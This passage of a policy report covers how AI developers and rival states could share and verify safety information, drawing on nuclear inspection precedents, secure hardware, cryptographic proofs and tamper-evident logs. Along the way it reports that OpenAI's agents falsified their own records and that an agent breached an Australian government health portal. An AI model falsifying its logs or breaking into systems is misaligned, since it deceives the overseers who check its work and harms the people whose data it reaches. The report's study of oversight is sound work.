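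The Forum also recommends that companies share near misses and other minor incidents voluntarily, so that officials do not get so many reports that they overlook the serious ones. That risk is real, but near misses may be what governments and the public most need to hear about. The crew of TWA Flight 514 never heard about the near miss that could have warned them. The Forum's members would at least hear one another's warnings, if companies chose to share them, but a developer outside the Forum might not. A body like NASA's reporting system could solve this, though its reports would be hard to keep anonymous with so few companies.

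The Forum wants to add more companies and is exploring how to share information with governments, but it has not proposed publishing what members share. Much of that information should stay confidential because, for example, a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Publishing how many warnings were shared each year, and how many led a member to change something, would reveal very little and would let outsiders judge whether the sharing was useful.

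### A proposal for quarterly filings

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which co-led the campaign to publish the White House framework, also wants companies to make confidential filings. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers report to the federal government every quarter on how much of their own AI research they have automated with AI. ARI worries that such automation could speed up progress so much that regulators' standards would always be out of date.

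Each filing would include the share of the company's computing power that went to AI systems working autonomously, and how much of their output a human had checked. ARI prefers such figures to companies' own estimates because an examiner can audit them. Companies would have to submit an extra filing within four business days of a significant change. The rules would apply to companies that had trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ calculations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

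ARI took the schedule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires American public companies to report every quarter and soon after major events. Investors can read those filings, but the reports ARI proposes would be confidential. Companies would publish summaries only of the part about safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish a yearly report combining the companies' data.

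This division is sensible because a rival could learn a lot about a company's plans from how it uses its computing power, while the share of AI-written work that a human checks is more informative about safety than about strategy. The division also fits with ARI's campaign against the secret framework, because the public needs to know the government's rules more than it needs each company's figures.

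The combined report would be difficult to keep anonymous. Suppose four companies file and the government reports that AI systems working autonomously use, on average, 30% of a company's computing power. If three of the companies announce figures of 15%, 20% and 25%, anyone can work out that the fourth company's figure is 60%. The government could publish a range instead of an average, or forbid companies to publish their own figures, though a ban would also restrict a company that wanted to be open about its research.

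ARI would protect candor by promising that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone" and by excusing honest errors that a company corrects on its own. Knowingly false statements would carry penalties. However, a truthful filing could still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties or a finding that the company had broken its own framework. A company that was automating its research faster than it could supervise the work would therefore still risk these consequences by disclosing this, and the government would have to be able to detect it if the company didn't report it.

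ARI proposes that federal examiners inspect each company from the start, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. Under ARI's proposal, the government would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and would never delegate that judgment to a private firm. The proposal does not provide for publishing the examiners' findings on individual companies. Unless Congress added such a provision, the public would see the standards and each company's framework, but not how well a particular company had done.

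## How rival states could check claims about AI without seeing the secrets

Federal examiners inside AI companies, as ARI proposes, might reassure Americans, but the Chinese government would have to take the word of officials from the country it was worried about. It would probably give even less weight to a verdict from an American industry body.

A favourable review is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have judged an unsafe company differently. A foreign government can't tell whether that is true of a body like INPO. The companies under review supply its directors and many of its reviewers. The companies' own government could order them to keep a dangerous project out of the review, and it might gain if false reassurance led rivals to slow down. Confidentiality makes this worse, because INPO does give some plants poor grades, and a foreign government that could see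 them would have more reason to believe the good ones.

Unfavourable findings are more convincing than favourable ones. A Chinese official had little reason to think that METR had made up its August findings about OpenAI's agents. But METR could not say what other American companies or the US government were doing.

A foreign government would learn more from tests that its own experts ran. Musk's proposal that American and Chinese companies test one another's models would partly allow this, though the testers might also learn things that help them compete. Arms control has faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy for decades.

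### Nuclear inspectors who keep secrets

Besides running OSART safety missions, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections, known as safeguards. A country declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the operator's accounts, and install seals and cameras.

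The agency's standard agreement with these countries requires it to protect the commercial and industrial secrets that inspectors learn. The agency may not publish the information it obtains or pass it to other governments. However, it can give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors and, if the country concerned agrees, publish summary figures.

The IAEA publishes its conclusions each year, and their wording depends on how much the inspectors could see. For a country with only the standard agreement, the agency normally concludes that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Some countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities there, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The assurance levels proposed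 for AI audits draw a similar distinction.

Other governments can accept the IAEA's conclusions without seeing the data, partly because the inspectors come from many countries and report to a board that includes rivals. Governments also do some checking themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, notes that the IAEA has benefited from satellite imagery and documents that governments gave it, including in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

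The system has two weaknesses that matter for AI. A country can refuse particular inspectors, much as OpenAI can refuse members of Transluce's staff. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises also accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. These five include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, so the IAEA has little experience of inspecting either one against its wishes.

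### Reading a warhead without seeing it

In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the purpose of inspection depends partly on when it happens. Inspectors can examine the material without learning secrets once a country has processed it enough to remove its original shape and composition. Before then, an exact measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

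The engineers' answer was an instrument with an "information barrier". In its simplest form, the UK government explains, a barrier takes data from a measuring device, processes it and gives a pass or fail against criteria set beforehand. For plutonium, it can work like this:

1. The host country places a sealed container in the instrument.
2. One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies differ from one type of plutonium atom to another. They show what share of the material is plutonium-240, which is low in weapons-grade plutonium.
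3. Another detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 emits them in small bursts, so the pattern of arrivals reveals how much plutonium-240 there is.
4. A computer inside the barrier divides that mass by the share to get the total. If it finds 120 grams of plutonium-240, making up 6% of the material, the container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium.
5. The computer compares the results with the agreed thresholds, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data.

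If the threshold was 500 grams, the inspectors would learn that the container held more than 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it held 2 kilograms.

Pass-or-fail results can still reveal secrets if inspectors can get enough of them. An inspector who could reset the threshold could halve the range of possible masses with each reading, and ten readings would narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of readings. The same would apply to pass-or-fail tests of a secret AI model.

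A green light also does not show that the container holds part of a weapon, because any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold would pass. To establish that it does, inspectors would have to track the object with seals and cameras from the moment it left a missile or a store.

Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said the technical work had succeeded in demonstrating that inspectors could verify even classified material without access to sensitive information, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The parties also drafted a model legal agreement. But new administrations in Washington and Moscow ended the initiative in 2002, two years after a conference of the treaty's members had called for its completion. Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

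Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that future efforts to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons can build on this work. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the model agreement could still be the basis of a new one. No treaty has yet used such an instrument to verify the dismantling of warheads, so nobody knows how well one would work against a government trying to cheat.

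Britain and Norway tried a different combination, pairing a country that has nuclear weapons with one that doesn't. Britain may not help Norway learn how to build a bomb, so it could not show Norwegian inspectors a British warhead's measurements even if the two governments trusted each other completely. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported on three years of joint work to a conference of the treaty's members. Their experts began designing an information barrier together, and in June 2009 they rehearsed an inspection in Norway, using a mock weapon and swapping roles so that Norway played the nuclear power.

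*The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* is mostly about "managed access", the rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive site without letting them see everything. One stated purpose of the work was to help countries with and without nuclear weapons understand each other's difficulties. An AI company hosting foreign inspectors would need similar rules, because a glance at an engineer's screen might reveal more than the test the inspectors came to run.

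### Who trusts the instrument?

According to the UK government, both sides need full confidence in an information barrier. The host worries that the instrument contains a hidden memory or transmitter that would let the inspectors take the data home, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. The inspectors could settle their doubts by taking the instrument apart after it had measured a warhead, but the host can't allow that because secret data might remain inside.

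The two sides can reduce the problem by building several identical copies. Suppose they build ten, and the inspectors randomly choose one to read the warhead and four others to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged one copy, there would be a 10% chance that the inspectors used it to read the warhead. If it had rigged two, there would be about an 11% chance that they used one and did not dismantle the other. Rigging more would make discovery more likely. This method relies on the inspectors recognising a rigged copy when they take it apart. Copies don't help if the fault is in a chip that all ten share and nobody knows to look for it.

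Confidence also depends on how people behave during an inspection. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead under observation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted". These were close allies with little reason to suspect each other. American and Chinese inspectors would probably find an unexplained delay or a broken seal far more alarming.

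### Four proposals for AI

A government may want to know whether a rival's companies tested a model before release, kept a training run below an agreed size or reported a serious incident. Such claims are harder to check than a container of plutonium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state could hide or disperse its data centres, and that finding one does not reveal what it is used for. Inspectors who tested only the products on sale would miss anything a company kept to itself. The paper also says that governments have historically rejected verification methods that risked leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets.

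*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks, and proposes combining several imperfect ones. If three checks each catch a violation half the time, and they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only one time in eight.

The field is young, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 explicitly about how to verify compliance with rules on the most advanced AI. The main ideas rely on technologies at very different stages of development.

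| Proposal | What it could show | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident records | That nobody has changed a log since a certain date | Public logs of the certificates that identify websites | An agreement to use such records for AI inspections between states |
| Tests inside secure hardware | A model's test result, without revealing the model or the questions | Commercial chips with a protected mode | Protection from an owner who can open the machine |
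| Cryptographic proofs | That a particular model produced a particular output | Proofs for single runs of fairly small language models | Affordable proofs for the training of a frontier model |
| Jointly trusted inspectors | Whether the records match what the company did | Nuclear inspectorates | A treaty, and inspectors whom both states accept |

Secure hardware is the closest equivalent to the information barrier. A developer encrypts its model and an evaluator encrypts its questions, and both go into a protected part of a chip that is supposed to stop even the machine's owner from looking inside. The chip runs the test, releases only the score, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

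But a rival state or its companies would own the machine. The TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory. Someone with the right key could forge the signed statement. The attack requires physical access, which the owner of a data centre has.

Beijing would also suspect an American chip of spying, and Washington would doubt a signature from a Chinese one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could develop verification tools together, as Britain and Norway did, so that each would trust the result. They would have to cooperate on as much of the underlying hardware as possible, since a trustworthy program proves nothing if it runs on a rigged chip. The paper also warns that joint work might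 expose what each side's technology can do, reveal model properties that help a rival, or give one side a chance to plant a backdoor.

Cryptographic proofs avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on trusting the machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took under 15 minutes to produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Training a model large enough to fall under California's law takes more than a trillion times as many calculations as one such run. Proofs can therefore cover a sample of a model's answers, but not yet the training of a frontier model.

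A proof also covers only the model the developer chose to submit. A company could prove that a well-behaved model had passed a test while using a more dangerous one internally. Someone still has to check which model is running, and the papers mostly rely on people for this.

Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, set an encouraging precedent in 1991 by creating a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. This is close to peer review between rivals, but each inspector has the backing of a government that wants to find violations, and the IAEA inspects the same sites. Such inspections would be harder for AI, because an inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to enrich it, but one who reads an AI company's training records may learn how to copy its methods.

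The draft AI treaty would create an international agency and require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, in almost the same words as the IAEA's standard agreement. Each country would also use its own satellites and signals intelligence to check compliance, and would promise not to interfere with others' monitoring, a rule taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government that distrusted the inspectors could then compare their conclusions with its own intelligence.

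### Opening 300 entries in a safety log

Tamper-evident records are the cheapest of the four ideas and need no new technology. Suppose a developer keeps a log of every safety test and incident and does not want a rival to read it. The developer runs the log through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that give the same string. The developer then publishes the string and keeps the log private.

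Months later, inspectors ask to see 300 entries chosen at random, and check that the entries the developer hands over match the fingerprint. They can do this without the rest of the log if the developer fingerprinted each entry separately, then combined the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprinted each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint was left. With a million entries, the developer has to supply about 20 other fingerprints for each entry it reveals. It also has to add a long random string to every entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise a rival could guess a short entry, such as "test passed", and check the guess against its fingerprint.

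Neither side should control which log entries the inspectors open. After the developer has published the log's fingerprint, each side can pick a secret number and publish that number's fingerprint. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to select the entries. Neither side can control the sum, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

If the developer falsified 1% of the entries, and inspectors always recognise a falsehood when they open one, the chance that they catch at least one is

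$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

The length of the log hardly matters, so 300 entries are about as good for a log of a million as for one of 50,000. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| What the developer falsified | Falsehoods that inspectors recognise | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of entries | All | 95% |
| 1% of entries | One in ten | 26% |
| 0.1% of entries | All | 26% |
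| 10 entries in a million | All | 0.3% |

Random checks work well against widespread cheating. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts from the July attack, so a random sample of 40 would have had a 94% chance of including at least one transcript with falsified entries. Random checks work badly against a developer that lies only about one disaster, so inspectors looking for such a lie should choose some entries themselves, such as those from a week when a data centre shut down without explanation.

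Recognising a false entry is the hard part, because "no unauthorised access" looks the same whether or not it is true. Inspectors need something to compare the entry with, such as another company's records or an employee's account. If they recognised only one falsehood in ten, they would have to open ten times as many entries to make up for it, 3,000 instead of 300.

The fingerprint shows only that the developer didn't change the entries after publishing it, not that the entries were true or complete. OpenAI's agents falsified their records as they worked, so a fingerprint taken that evening would have matched the false entries. A developer can also leave an incident out of the log, or keep a second log that it never mentions.

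Publishing a fingerprint of its log every day makes it harder for a developer to lie, because it has to decide what to falsify before it knows which events will matter and can't change the log unnoticed after an accident. To find omissions, inspectors could compare the log with electricity bills or with the hours the developer's chips were busy, much as METR checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' messages. This would work only if someone other than the developer had kept those records.

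### The United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but apparently not to any checks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the first dialogue had taken place during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages quoted from both announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections or verification.

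According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement after the talks included the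 military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement. It would be one of the hardest AI promises to verify, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is still nominally involved, and the logs that would show this are among a country's most secret. Fingerprints could at least keep the logs intact for an inquiry after a crisis, but a government would have to be willing to open them.

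The incident channel is more promising, because some incidents leave evidence in the other country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely reason to send a notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The attacked country could compare the warning with its own records, and could also notice if no warning came. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. For incidents that stay inside a company, the other country would have to rely entirely on the sender's honesty.

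Triolo also points out that each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The US federal government has so far left this mostly to the states. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A warning detailed enough to help the other side stop an attack might also reveal what the model can do.

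An international inspectorate looks unlikely for now. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. According to Bessent, China is buying few of the American chips still available to it while it develops its own. Any scheme based on secure hardware would therefore have to cover chips from both countries.

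Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). By the start of that month, neither government appears to have announced any commitment to verify the other's claims about AI. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be a useful start, because neither country can rely on the other's test results until they agree on what the tests should measure.
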